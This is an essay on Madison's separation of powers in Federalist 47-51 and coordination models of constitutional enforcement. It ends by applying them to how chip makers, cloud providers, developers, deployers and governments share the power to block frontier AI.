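# Madison's separation of powers and divided authority over frontier AI

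## The problem Madison set out to solve

The separation of powers is the principle that different people should make a country's laws, carry them out and judge cases under them. The United States Constitution of 1787 bases the national government on this principle. James Madison of Virginia, who helped write the Constitution and later became the fourth president, wrote the best-known defense of how it separates powers. He published this defense in five newspaper essays between 30 January and 6 February 1788, while the states were deciding whether to ratify. The essays are now numbers 47 to 51 of *The Federalist*, a series that Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote under the shared pen name Publius. Because they shared the name, the authorship of some essays is uncertain. Hamilton also claimed number 50, for example, but the internal evidence favors Madison. Madison called the branches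 of government "departments", and he called it an encroachment when one department took over authority that belonged to another.

The Constitution was to replace the Articles of Confederation, which the states had ratified in 1781. Under the Articles, as Carrington (2025) recounts in *The Obscurity Which Reigns*, a single-chamber Congress held all national power, and there was no independent national executive or judiciary. The Constitution created both, but its critics complained that it did not keep the branches separate.

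### The charge of mixed powers

The critics took their standard from the French political writer Montesquieu. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he argued from experience that people with power tend to abuse it and push it as far as it will go, and that a government therefore needs an arrangement in which power checks power. He wanted the three kinds of power kept in different hands because a king or senate that both makes and executes the laws may make tyrannical ones in order to execute them tyrannically. Similarly, a judge who also legislates has arbitrary control over the life and liberty of the people in court.

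Pennsylvania's ratifying convention approved the Constitution on 12 December 1787 by 46 votes to 23. The losing side published its objections, and newspapers in many other states reprinted them, according to Teaching American History's edition of the dissent. *The Address and Reasons of Dissent of the Minority of the Convention* (1787) quoted Montesquieu at length and complained of an "undue and dangerous mixture of the powers of government". The dissenters objected mainly to the Senate. Senators would vote on laws, approve the president's appointments and judge the impeachments of officers whose appointments they had approved. Treaties would be supreme law, and the president could make one with the votes of only ten senators, two thirds of the minimum quorum. The dissenters also asked who would try the senators. During the convention, the delegate Robert Whitehill had objected on the same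 ground to the vice president's casting vote in the Senate, as Yeates recorded in *Notes of the Pennsylvania Ratification Convention*.

Levin's *The Separation of Powers*, a modern account sympathetic to Madison, grants that the Constitution's critics "had a point", because it does involve each branch in the work of the others.

Madison accepted the critics' principle and stated it more strongly than they had. In *Federalist, no. 47* he wrote that the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial powers in the same hands "may justly be pronounced the very definition of tyranny". He applied this to one ruler or many, whether they inherited office, appointed themselves or won an election. By this definition, an elected assembly that holds all three powers is a tyranny even if it has never abused them.

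Madison disputed the meaning of Montesquieu's maxim. Montesquieu had drawn it from the British constitution, under which the departments shared much of their power. The king could veto any law, made treaties that had the force of legislation and appointed the judges. The House of Lords tried impeachments and was the highest court of appeal. Montesquieu admired this system as the mirror of political liberty, so he can hardly have meant that the departments should have no share in one another's work. Madison read him as meaning that freedom ends where the people who hold the whole power of one department also hold the whole power of another. Madison also examined eleven state constitutions and found none that kept the departments fully apart. Maryland's drafters, for example, declared that the three powers should be "forever separate and distinct" but let the legislature appoint the chief executive.

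This is a persuasive interpretation of Montesquieu but a loose test for a constitution, because it catches only the complete merging of powers. The Senate that worried the Pennsylvanians, which held part of the executive power and part of the judicial power, passes easily. Madison left himself room to take the argument further at the end of the essay, where he admitted that no state had adequately provided for maintaining in practice the separation set out in its constitution.

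### Parchment barriers

Two days later, in *The Federalist 48*, he took up that admission. He asked whether it was enough to mark the boundaries of the departments precisely in a constitution and "to trust to these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power." Most state constitutions had relied on such barriers, and Madison thought experience had shown this to be a mistake. He argued that the separation of the departments would not last unless they overlapped enough to give each some constitutional control over the others. On this view, the Senate's vote on appointments, which the dissenters saw as a breach of the separation, helps preserve it.

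Madison expected the worst encroachments to come from the legislature. An elected assembly is confident of its support among the people. Its powers are wide and hard to define, so it can hide an encroachment inside a complicated law. It also controls the public's money and has great influence over the pay of everyone else in government. Carrington adds that Americans trusted legislatures and suspected executives because colonial assemblies had spent years fighting governors appointed by the king. The argument about paper limits, though, does not depend on which department is strongest.

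Madison took his evidence from two states. Virginia's constitution expressly required the departments to be kept separate, but Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported in his *Notes on the State of Virginia* that all three powers had ended up with the legislature anyway. The executive and the judges depended on the legislators for their pay, and some of them for their posts, so they were unlikely to resist. If they did, the assembly could pass its decisions as statutes, which bound them. It had accordingly decided many questions of right that belonged to the courts, and its direction of the executive during sessions was becoming "habitual and familiar". Jefferson wrote that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one", and he took no comfort from the fact that Virginians had elected them.

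The other state was Pennsylvania, whose Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784 to inquire whether the legislature and the executive had kept to the state constitution. The Council found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public to consider, a step the constitution required. The legislature had also violated the right to trial by jury, changed judges' salaries that were supposed to be fixed, and often decided cases that belonged to the courts. The executive had breached the constitution too, but Madison attributed many of those breaches to the war and most of the rest to the legislature's wishes.

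Madison was an advocate, and he chose only two states as evidence. Virginia is still a useful case because Jefferson explains that the written clause failed when the officials who should have defended it depended on the legislature for their pay. The Pennsylvania evidence is weaker because it comes from a council that Madison himself described four days later as gripped by faction, though both parties on the council agreed to most of the facts. Carrington also finds that legislatures well beyond these two states often exercised substantial control over the other branches in the 1770s and 1780s, despite emphatic separation clauses.

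### Why not ask the people?

If officeholders ignore the written limits, an obvious remedy is to appeal to the people, who granted the powers. Jefferson had proposed this in a draft constitution for Virginia. Any two of the three branches could call a convention if each agreed, by a two-thirds vote, that someone had breached the constitution or that it needed changing.

In his reply, *The Federalist 49*, Madison granted that the people are the only legitimate source of power and that a way to appeal to them should stay open for "great and extraordinary occasions". But he thought such appeals would fail as a routine remedy. If the legislature won over just a third of the members of one other branch, it could stop the remaining branch from getting a convention. Frequent appeals would also suggest that the government was always defective, and would weaken the respect that institutions gain with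 age. And they would stir up public passions over constitutional questions, which Americans had so far settled while unusually united by war.

His greatest objection was that the wrong side would usually win. The executive and the judiciary were the branches most likely to appeal, but their members were few and, in the judges' case, remote from the public. Legislators were numerous, lived among the voters and had friends and relations everywhere. The influence that had won them seats in the assembly would also win them seats in the convention, where they would judge their own conduct. Even when the abuse was too flagrant for their influence to protect them, party loyalty and attachment to famous men would decide the matter rather than its merits.

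*The Federalist 50* considers holding the appeals at fixed dates instead. Reviews held close together would take place while the quarrels were still heated. If they were far apart, the prospect of censure in ten or twenty years would not stop an assembly that badly wanted something now, and the abuse would have done its harm or become entrenched by the time the reviewers met. Pennsylvania had tried such reviews. Several members of its Council of Censors had held high office in the period under review, and fourteen had sat in the assembly. The council split into two fixed parties, and the same members opposed each other on every question, however unrelated the questions were. Madison had never heard that the council's rulings changed what anyone did, and he believed that in one case the legislature rejected its interpretation and got its way. He thought excluding former officeholders would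 not have helped much, since their replacements would have come from the same parties and known less.

Madison conceded that a single experiment in peculiar circumstances might not be conclusive. It does support a narrower but important point, that a reviewer who cannot compel anyone can be right and still change nothing. Madison had rejected both written limits and appeals to the people as the everyday safeguard, so in *Federalist 51* he turned to the internal structure of government, where rival officeholders might keep one another in their places.

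### Two usual answers to concentrated power

People who worry about concentrated power tend to propose one of two remedies. One is to let rivals balance each other. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith named this idea countervailing power in *American Capitalism* (1952), a chapter of which he reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001). He argued that in industries with a few giant firms, strong buyers and organized workers restrain a powerful seller. Economists had long assumed that competitors did this. Steel companies in the early 1920s still worked their men twelve hours a day and seventy-two hours a week, and in Galbraith's account the companies' power led to the creation of the steelworkers' union. He thought countervailing power largely develops on its own, because those who deal with a powerful firm need to organize and can win a share of its profits by doing so. Looking back, he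 wrote that the answer to monopoly had become "less and less the rule of law" and more and more the pressure of opposing bargaining power.

The idea has had a mixed reception in economics. Large buyers often get discounts, but Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, reports that it is unclear whether they pass the savings on, and that in some models stronger buyers leave consumers paying more. In studies of pharmaceuticals and hospital services, large buyers got better prices only where suppliers competed with one another, not where they faced a monopoly. Both findings carry over to politics, where countervailing power means one actor's having enough power to resist or deter another. Two strong parties may settle at the expense of a third, and an actor's size is of limited use if it has no alternative to the party it is dealing with.

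The other remedy is to bind everyone by law. A constitutional constraint is a limit on power set by law that the powerful cannot change at will. In 1656 the English republican James Harrington called a community that lived this way an "empire of laws and not of men". The last condition in the definition is the harder one to meet. Virginia's separation clause was law, but the assembly could turn its own encroachments into binding statutes, so in practice it could change the limit whenever it liked.

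Both remedies rest on the view that unchecked power is wrong even when its holder is kind. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this wrong domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the example of an employee whose boss could fire them for speaking out for or against the government. At election time the boss lets them say what they like, but could withdraw that permission at any time. Non-domination means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power to interfere, even if that power goes unused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism*, the remedy for having a master is "to render him less of a master" rather than to make him a better person. Philosophers still disagree about what kind of check is enough. Some ask for effective rules that everyone knows, others for control by the people whom the power affects.

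People now ask Madison's question about artificial intelligence. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. Compute means the chips and data centers needed to train and run such models, and deployment means making a model available for use, inside an organization or to customers. Someone who controlled the weights, compute and deployment could use a very capable system for any purpose without anyone else's consent, much as Jefferson's assembly could make law, direct the executive and decide cases. Several companies and governments now share this control, but much of what limits each of them is written in company policies, contracts and statutes. As in Virginia, whether those limits hold depends on whether someone else has the power and a reason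 to enforce them.

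## How rivals inside one constitution can enforce its rules

Madison began *The Federalist 51* by asking how to keep the departments separate in practice, because "exterior provisions", by which he meant written limits and appeals to the people, had proved inadequate. His answer was to arrange the interior of the government so that its parts would keep one another in place through their ordinary dealings. He said he was offering only a few general observations, and later writers have worked extensively on what he left out.

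### Means and motives

Madison wrote that each department should have "a will of its own". Followed strictly, this would require the people to choose legislators, executives and judges through entirely separate channels. He allowed exceptions, mainly for judges, but he thought that an executive or judge who depended on the legislature for pay would be independent in name only. Virginia's executive and judges had been in roughly that position.

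An independent official may still do nothing when another department encroaches. Madison therefore wrote that the "great security" against concentrated power is to give the people who run each department the "necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist. The means are legal powers to block or resist another officeholder, such as a veto or control of money, and they have to be in proportion to the danger of attack. The motives are the personal interests that lead an officeholder to use those powers.

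Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition" and that the officeholder's interest must be "connected with the constitutional rights of the place". For example, a senator who wants influence has it because the Senate votes on appointments. A president who fills posts without that vote takes away some of the senator's own influence, and the senator has legal ways to respond. This check can work even if neither of them cares about the constitution for its own sake.

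Madison conceded that needing rivalry between departments might reflect poorly on human nature, but wrote that "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Because people have to govern people, a government must be able to control both the governed and itself. He considered elections the main control on government and called the rivalry between departments one of the "auxiliary precautions". He observed that people who arrange lower offices already try to make each a check on another, so that private interest protects public rights. The rest of the essay adjusts the design to unequal departments, since an elected legislature is naturally the strongest, and adds the protection of state governments and many competing interests.

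The word "constitutional" appears twice in the central passage and is important to Madison's argument. The ambition he describes belongs to people whose offices and powers come from the law. Because the law assigns those powers, it also defines when one officeholder has encroached on another, and the rivals enforce those limits.

### Rivalry without rules

Countervailing power can protect people for a while without any law, but the terms of that protection depend on the parties' relative strength. If one party grows stronger, it can demand more, and there is no agreed limit for anyone to defend. Madison compared a society in which the stronger faction can easily oppress the weaker to a state of nature, where no weak individual is safe from a strong one. He added that even the strong eventually want a government that protects everybody, because "the uncertainty of their condition" means they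 can't be sure of staying strong.

Rivals may also find that cooperating serves them better than competing. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson, 2011), a study of why powerful people obey constitutions, points out that Madison never explained why the branches would reliably compete instead of colluding. Two equally strong branches could stay perfectly balanced while dividing between themselves the rights of people who control neither branch.

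### Rules without rivals

*The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) recounts how, under the Articles of Confederation, Congress decided what the war required and the states were supposed to supply it. Each state had a reason to hold back and let the others pay, and Congress could not punish a state that did. Congress printed money to cover the gap, and in 1779 the continental dollar fell to a twentieth of its value in coin. When Congress asked for the power to charge a 5 percent duty on imports, Rhode Island's refusal defeated the request because any change to the Articles needed every state's approval. Madison concluded in 1787 that the Articles reflected a "mistaken confidence" in the justice and good faith of the state legislatures.

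Levinson objects that adding the courts as an enforcer, as most constitutional lawyers would, does not explain why, in a phrase borrowed from the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". Courts proved weak in the early United States. After the Federalist Party lost the elections of 1800, its judges kept their seats, and Thomas Jefferson complained that the party had retreated into the judiciary as a stronghold. The new Congress, which his party controlled, repealed the previous year's law on the courts, started impeaching Federalist judges and frightened the Supreme Court into submission.

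An enforcer with force of its own raises a different problem, because it must be held to the rules too. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that someone bound only to himself is not bound, since a sovereign who can make and repeal laws will repeal any that trouble him. In *Federalist 51*, Madison considered a hereditary or self-appointed authority that would stand above the contending parties and protect the weaker one. He thought it a precarious security at best, since it might join the oppressors or turn on both sides. Enforcement therefore runs into a regress, the enforcement regress, in which a rule needs an enforcer, who must be bound by another rule, which needs another enforcer.

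Madison's solution was to have the enforcers restrain one another, so that nobody has to stand above them all. Levinson calls a constitution self-enforcing when powerful people find it in their interest to keep to its rules, given how others will react if they don't. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) extend the idea to law in general and argue that a legal order can rest on punishments that many people carry out separately, with no central enforcer. Whether people will carry out these punishments depends heavily on what each expects the others to do.

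### Resistance as a coordination problem

The political scientist Barry Weingast turned that dependence into a model. His *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the defense of rights as a coordination problem, in which each person's best action depends on what the others do. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005) begins with the simplest case, a sovereign who controls the government and two citizens who can stop the sovereign only by acting together. Each citizen loses something by resisting, so each wants to resist only if the other will. Their situations also differ, because the sovereign may attack only one of them and may even share the proceeds with the other. Weingast argues that people have great difficulty resolving such differences without something to coordinate them, and that limits on government last only when officials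 are better off respecting them.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose an executive tries to take over some of a court's cases, and the court loses 4 if the attempt succeeds. Only the court and the legislature, called the guardians, can resist. Each loses 1 by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both join. If both do, the court keeps its cases and the executive can threaten neither again. If the encroachment succeeds, the executive may then attack the legislature, which would have no ally left and would also lose 4. Let *q* be the legislature's estimate of the probability that this second attack follows.

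| | Legislature joins | Legislature stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Court resists** | Court loses 1; legislature loses 1 | Court loses 5; legislature expects to lose 4*q* |
| **Court gives in** | Court loses 4; legislature expects to lose 1 + 4*q* | Court loses 4; legislature expects to lose 4*q* |

If the legislature is sure that the court will resist, it loses 1 by joining and expects to lose 4*q* by staying out, so it joins only if *q* is above one quarter. The court has already been attacked, so its only doubt is whether the legislature will help. If it puts the chance of help at *p*, it loses 1 + 4(1 − *p*) on average by resisting and 4 by giving in, so it resists only if *p* is also above one quarter.

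Now suppose the legislature knows from experience that 20 of every 100 executives will take whatever they can and would certainly attack the legislature next, while the other 80 would never attack it. If no rule protects the court's cases, both kinds of executive may be equally likely to take them, perhaps because they find the judges slow. The legislature then can't infer from the encroachment which kind it is facing. Its estimate stays at 20 in 100 and its expected loss is 0.8, so it stays out. The court foresees this and gives in, since losing 4 is better than losing 5.

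A public rule that forbids each department to take over another's work changes the calculation. The 20 grasping executives break it anyway. Suppose that only 10 of the other 80 do, by mistake or in an emergency. A legislature that sees a breach is then facing one of 30 executives, 20 of whom will attack it next. Its estimate of the chance of attack rises to two thirds and its expected loss to about 2.7, well above what it would lose by resisting. The legislature can now learn more from the same act because most of the other executives avoid it.

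The legislature still has to believe that the court will resist. With *q* at two thirds, it joins only if it puts the chance of that above three eighths. So there are two stable outcomes. Either both resist because each expects the other to, or neither resists because neither expects the other to. Publishing the rule helps here as well, because both guardians can see a breach and each knows that the other can see it. Madison made a similar point in an October 1788 letter to Jefferson, which Levinson quotes. He thought a written right could serve as "a signal for rousing & uniting the superior force of the community" against rulers who acted contrary to the people's interests. An executive who expects both guardians to resist has nothing to gain by encroaching, so the rule holds without either of them having to act.

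The example also shows that the executive can buy off the legislature. If the executive offers it a payment of 2 to stay out, the legislature does better by accepting, even with *q* at two thirds. An executive who values the cases as highly as the court does would still come out ahead by 2. Shared rules make such a deal easier to recognize and more frightening to accept, but not impossible. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on whether the guardians' own ambitions are tied to the powers they are supposed to defend.

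### Two cases, and a poor survival rate

Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II and then James II had moved against the Whigs, one of the country's two parties, while the Tories mostly went along. James then turned on the Tories too, which taught them their value of *q*, and leaders of both parties combined to replace him. In 1689 the Declaration of Rights listed royal acts that both parties condemned as illegal, which gave each a reason to react the next time the crown attacked the other.

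The American election of 1800 is closer to the case that matters most, in which people who are not under attack join in. In Weingast's account, quoted by the economics website Econlib, Madison and Jefferson both believed by then that the Constitution had failed. But enough Federalist voters changed sides to vote President John Adams out, because they agreed with Jefferson that their own party was using its powers illegitimately. Jefferson's followers, many of whom had opposed the Constitution in 1788, then joined the remaining Federalists in supporting it. This fits the model well, though voters have many reasons for changing sides and it is hard to know how much this one mattered.

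Neither case explains why the rivals would keep the constitution itself. Levinson considers this the larger gap in Madison's theory. If a determined majority can ignore a written right, it can presumably also ignore the clause that creates a Senate, and Madison never explained why rules about structure should be any harder to ignore. Levinson offers some reasons why they might be. People who disagree about almost everything still gain from having a settled way to decide, and replacing one takes a lot of effort. Parties that expect to take turns in power have a reason to leave independent courts alone. Over time, parties and advocacy groups also organize themselves around the existing institutions, and that work would be wasted if the institutions changed.

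Even an autocrat may want to be restrained. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader can attract more support by organizing supporters into a court that can bring the leader down. Without such a court, they have little reason to believe the leader's promises to reward them. The law professor Josh Chafetz replied to Levinson that interest is only part of the explanation, because some officials and citizens obey a constitution out of a sense of moral duty. He is probably right, and that sense of duty would make resistance more likely, but Madison was trying to build a system that would work even when few people felt it.

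This kind of enforcement often fails. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that about half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within sixteen years. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, ask why the American one has lasted so much longer. Two of their conditions apply directly to the game. A constitution has to create focal points, which are rules clear enough for citizens to coordinate around when officials break them. It also has to lower the stakes of politics. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* explains that if the law limits what a government can do, people have less to fear when their opponents win, and less reason to support unconstitutional action to keep them out. Vague limits do neither. In the example, a court and a legislature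 that read the rule differently would disagree about what counts as a breach, and each would be right to doubt that the other would join it.

### Does a varied society do the real work?

The political scientist Robert Dahl disagreed with Madison and his admirers about what protects a society from its majority. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), according to a summary on adambrown.info, Dahl argued that institutional checks cannot prevent a majority from acting, and that the country's size is no guarantee against a stable majority. He thought people had credited the Constitution with restraining majorities and neglected social checks and balances, which matter more. If so, a society needs many independent groups to be safe, even under Madison's constitution, and with them it would be fairly safe under quite different ones.

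Madison would have accepted much of this. He told Jefferson in the same letter of 1788 that real power in America lay with the majority of the community. If an insurrection alarmed both people and government, he wrote, no written prohibition would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. *Federalist 51* relies on a great variety of interests to make an oppressive majority unlikely. The short lives of most constitutions also support Dahl's argument, since many countries have adopted written limits and lost them anyway.

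But a variety of social groups will not automatically act together. In Weingast's model, the sovereign can still violate the rights of groups with different interests one at a time. Adding groups may even make this easier, because more people can dismiss any given encroachment as someone else's problem. The groups need a common standard for recognizing a breach, and some of them need legal powers to act on it. Pennsylvania's Council of Censors had plenty of disagreement among its members but changed nothing, because its rulings were not binding. Dahl argues persuasively that a constitution cannot create independent groups where none exist, but it is much less clear that such groups can do without a constitution.

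Dahl's own ideal was polyarchy, a system in which groups compete for power and many people take part. According to the essay *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, polyarchy is meant to ensure that no one has unchecked power to decide, and its moral basis lies in the Madisonian system that Dahl rejected. On that reading, Dahl and Madison disagree mostly about what makes the checks work.

### Do rival ambitions add up to the public good?

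In *The Invisible Hand in Legal and Political Theory*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2010) grants that rivals may check each other but asks why anyone else should benefit. He compares Madison's argument with Adam Smith's case for markets. In a competitive market, prices give a seller who cares only about profit a reason to supply what buyers want. Vermeule finds no equivalent in the separation of powers. A department that blocks a useful law to protect its own standing bears little of the resulting harm, and nothing makes it bear the rest.

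Vermeule argues that bargaining between the departments does not solve this problem. Officials bluff and hold out for more, no outside body enforces their agreements, and the officials who made an agreement eventually leave office. Congress also has hundreds of members who want different things, so a bargain may not benefit even the department that makes it.

Vermeule argues that nothing in Madison's design ensures more liberty overall, even if liberty was Madison's aim. Obstacles to passing laws may make a government leave people alone, but they also block laws that would protect people from an oppressive state government or from one another. The design therefore trades some people's liberty for other people's. Vermeule even doubts that the rivalry produces a stable pattern, and suggests that its results may be a random walk through political accidents.

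This criticism seems right about the claim that checks and balances produce good policy, but Madison's central claim was smaller. Law & Liberty's *The Rational Federalist* also likens him to Smith, and takes his point to be that the structure channels ambition in ways that reduce the risk of tyranny, which Madison defined as legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands. That requires much less agreement between private and public interests than producing good policy would. Even if officeholders don't want good laws, the three powers will not end up in the same hands if enough officeholders want to keep their own.

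Even the smaller claim has a weakness, because ambitious officials may resist legitimate uses of power they dislike as well as encroachments. A court may denounce a law that the legislature passed to correct a bad ruling. A public rule helps because the other guardians can check the court's complaint against it and stay out of the dispute if the complaint is baseless. The rule gives less help to people whose main danger is private violence or a local tyrant and who need the national government to act. A design that fails these people does poorly by Madison's own standard, since he wanted a government that could control the governed before it controlled itself.

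### Protection from a master

A balance of power alone is a poor way to secure non-domination, which Pettit describes as freedom from a master. If a weak party is safe only because a strong ally chooses to help, the ally has become its new master, though perhaps a kinder one. Pettit therefore prefers what he calls constitutional provision to leaving the parties to defend themselves with whatever resources they have. Under constitutional provision, a legal authority that is itself under control removes or punishes the power to dominate.

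Madison's design comes reasonably close to meeting that demand. The law limits what each officeholder may do, and the guardians have selfish reasons to react when someone exceeds those limits, so the protection does not depend on anyone's kindness. Pettit's employer could, on a whim, withdraw an employee's permission to speak, but an executive facing two alert guardians cannot take over the court's cases that easily.

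However, the guardians defend someone else only when the attack suggests that they may be next. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, conclude that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery. The exception fits the logic of the game. Enslaved people held no office and had no vote, and the law gave their owners power over them. An owner who used that power broke no rule, and free citizens who saw it had no reason to think that they would be next.

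## The power to block

The guardians in Weingast's model can choose to resist only if the law gives them the power to do so. American constitutional law gives officeholders five main blocking powers: the presidential veto, control of money, confirmation of appointments, impeachment and judicial review. These powers differ in how many people must agree to use them and in what happens when nobody acts.

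### Five American checks

A president who objects to a bill can return it to Congress unsigned. It then becomes law only if two thirds of the members voting in each chamber pass it again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2026). If every member votes, an override takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators, so 146 representatives or 34 senators can sustain a veto. A president and 34 senators can stop a bill that the other 501 members of Congress support. The chamber where the bill began votes first, and if the override fails there, the other chamber does not vote.

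On 8 January 2026 the House voted on whether to override President Donald Trump's veto of a bill to finish a water pipeline in Colorado. The Clerk of the House's *Roll Call 9* (2026) records 248 votes for the override and 177 against. An override needs two-thirds of the members voting, in this case 284 of 425, so the supporters fell 36 short despite a majority of 71. At that turnout, 142 votes were enough to sustain the veto. Congress had passed the same bill without objection a month earlier, as Cama reported in *House fails to override Trump vetoes* (2026), and all 177 votes against the override came from the president's own party.

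Congress rarely overrides a veto. Presidents had issued 2,596 vetoes by December 2024, and Congress had overridden 112 of them, or 4.3 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. presidents*. That rate somewhat understates Congress's ability to override, because it includes pocket vetoes, which Congress cannot override. In a pocket veto, Congress adjourns before the president's time to sign runs out, and the unsigned bill dies. Congress has also done better on bills that fund the government. The Congressional Research Service (2019) counted 83 vetoes of such bills, of which Congress overrode 12, or 14.5 percent. But no count of vetoes includes the bills that Congress dropped because it expected a veto.

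In *Federalist 51*, Madison considered a veto that nobody could override. He doubted that it would be safe or sufficient, because an executive might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The two-thirds rule is a compromise that lets an executive block legislation with modest support, but not with almost none.

The other checks mostly belong to Congress and the courts. No money may leave the Treasury unless a law provides for it, so either chamber can refuse to fund something. The president's choices for senior offices and judgeships need the Senate's approval. The House can impeach (formally charge) an official by a simple majority, but removal requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present. The Senate has never removed a president. Courts can refuse to apply laws and orders that violate the Constitution, a power called judicial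 review. The Constitution doesn't expressly mention this power, which the Supreme Court asserted in *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803.

| Check | Who holds it | What it takes | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | President | One refusal, which two thirds of each chamber can override | An unsigned bill becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, if Congress is in session |
| Money | Either chamber of Congress | A majority against the funding | Funding that needs renewal runs out |
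| Confirmation | Senate | A majority against the nominee | The nominee doesn't take office |
| Impeachment | House, then Senate | A majority of the House and two thirds of the Senate | The official stays |
| Judicial review | Courts | A lawsuit and a majority of the judges hearing it | The law or order stands |

The last column largely determines whom a check protects. Congress can withhold money or leave a post empty by doing nothing, so these powers are good defenses against an executive who needs its help. Congress has a much harder time stopping something the executive is already doing. In 2019 Trump declared a national emergency to get money for a border wall after Congress had refused to provide the full amount. Congress voted to end the emergency, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. The veto is supposed to protect the executive from the legislature, but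 here it protected an executive who had bypassed the legislature's control of money. Thirty-four senators are also enough to keep an impeached president in office. Anyone designing a power to block therefore has to ask what will happen if the block succeeds, because the power favors that outcome.

### The price of many veto points

Each check adds a veto point, a place where one actor's refusal stops a decision. The political scientist Juan Linz thought that separating the executive from the legislature put democracy at risk. In a parliamentary system, a majority of the legislature can dismiss the government. A president serves a fixed term and stays in office even if the legislature opposes everything the president wants. Linz and his followers inferred that presidents have little reason to form coalitions and parties have little reason to stay in them. A president without a majority will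 then be unable to pass laws, and the constitution provides no way to end the deadlock before the next election.

George Tsebelis, another political scientist, added a theory of veto players, the actors who must agree before a policy can change. The number of veto players in a system determines how stable its policies are. In a 1995 article, Tsebelis argued that an inability to change policy has different results in parliamentary and presidential systems. A parliament can replace a government that is stuck, but where the constitution rules that out, people may replace their leaders by unconstitutional means.

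The raw numbers seem to support critics of presidential systems. Cheibub's *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* examined every democracy that existed between 1946 and 2002. In any given year, a parliamentary democracy had a 1.71 percent chance of collapsing and a presidential one 4.16 percent, which imply expected lives of about 58 and 24 years. The United States is the only long-lived democracy with a presidential system. The eighteen main countries of Latin America, where presidents are the norm, held 9 percent of the world's population but had 37 percent of the world's 157 changes between democracy and dictatorship.

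Cheibub nevertheless concluded that the separation of powers does not cause presidential democracies to collapse, because the evidence does not support the steps by which it was supposed to do so. Presidents form coalitions less often than prime ministers do, but more often than Linz's theory predicts. Presidents whose governments lack a majority get their laws passed about as often as majority coalitions do, and presidential democracies have survived under every kind of government. Wealth, size and location each fail to explain why presidential democracies collapse more often. Cheibub's explanation is that they are more likely to follow military dictatorships, and that democracies with a military past are more fragile than those that follow civilian dictatorships.

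This explanation has weaker support than the criticism of Linz. Cheibub and Limongi had themselves reported an earlier finding that presidential democracies collapse sooner even when they follow the same kind of dictatorship as other democracies. In *Explaining democratic survival globally (1946-2002)*, Sing studied 85 countries and agreed that presidential democracies are not inherently more likely to collapse, but found that a military past does not explain why some of them do. Countries also rarely change their form of government, so it is hard to separate the effects of a constitution from those of the country that adopted it. On this evidence, Madison's design probably does not cause democracies to collapse, though nobody has satisfactorily explained why so many democracies with similar designs collapsed early.

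Tsebelis's point about policy stability holds whichever side of this dispute is right, since a democracy can last for centuries and still be slow to pass laws. That slowness is useful when the existing rules are good, but it is a disadvantage when a technology changes within months and has no rules yet, because every veto point in the legislature then helps those who prefer to leave it unregulated.

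### Who can stop what in frontier AI

The powers to block frontier AI come from who owns the things a model needs and which laws apply to those owners, not from a constitution that assigns them.

| Who | What they can stop | What they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and export licensers | The delivery of new chips | The use of chips already delivered |
| Cloud providers | Training or running a model in their data centers | Work in other people's data centers |
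| Developers holding the weights | Training, releasing or giving access to their own models | Rivals' models, and copies of weights they have published |
| Deployers | An AI system's actions in their own organization | The same model's use elsewhere |
| Governments | Whatever their laws allow them to license, forbid or order | Most activity in other countries |

Control is most concentrated at the start of the supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Each depends on suppliers in several countries. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) reports that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. A government that licenses exports can therefore delay a rival's expansion for years, but refusing a license affects only future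 deliveries. Smugglers also get some chips to forbidden buyers.

A cloud provider can act faster, because it can cut off a customer whose model is already running. But it has strong commercial reasons not to, and the largest AI companies have made long commitments to their suppliers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Dependence on that scale lets each side threaten the other, since losing service would badly hurt the developer and losing the developer would leave the provider with expensive, unused data centers. Some developers avoid this mutual dependence by owning their data centers, and Google also designs its own AI chips.

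Developers have the widest control over a model as long as they keep its weights private. They can decline to train it, delay its release or withdraw it from customers. They permanently lose most of this control if they publish the weights.

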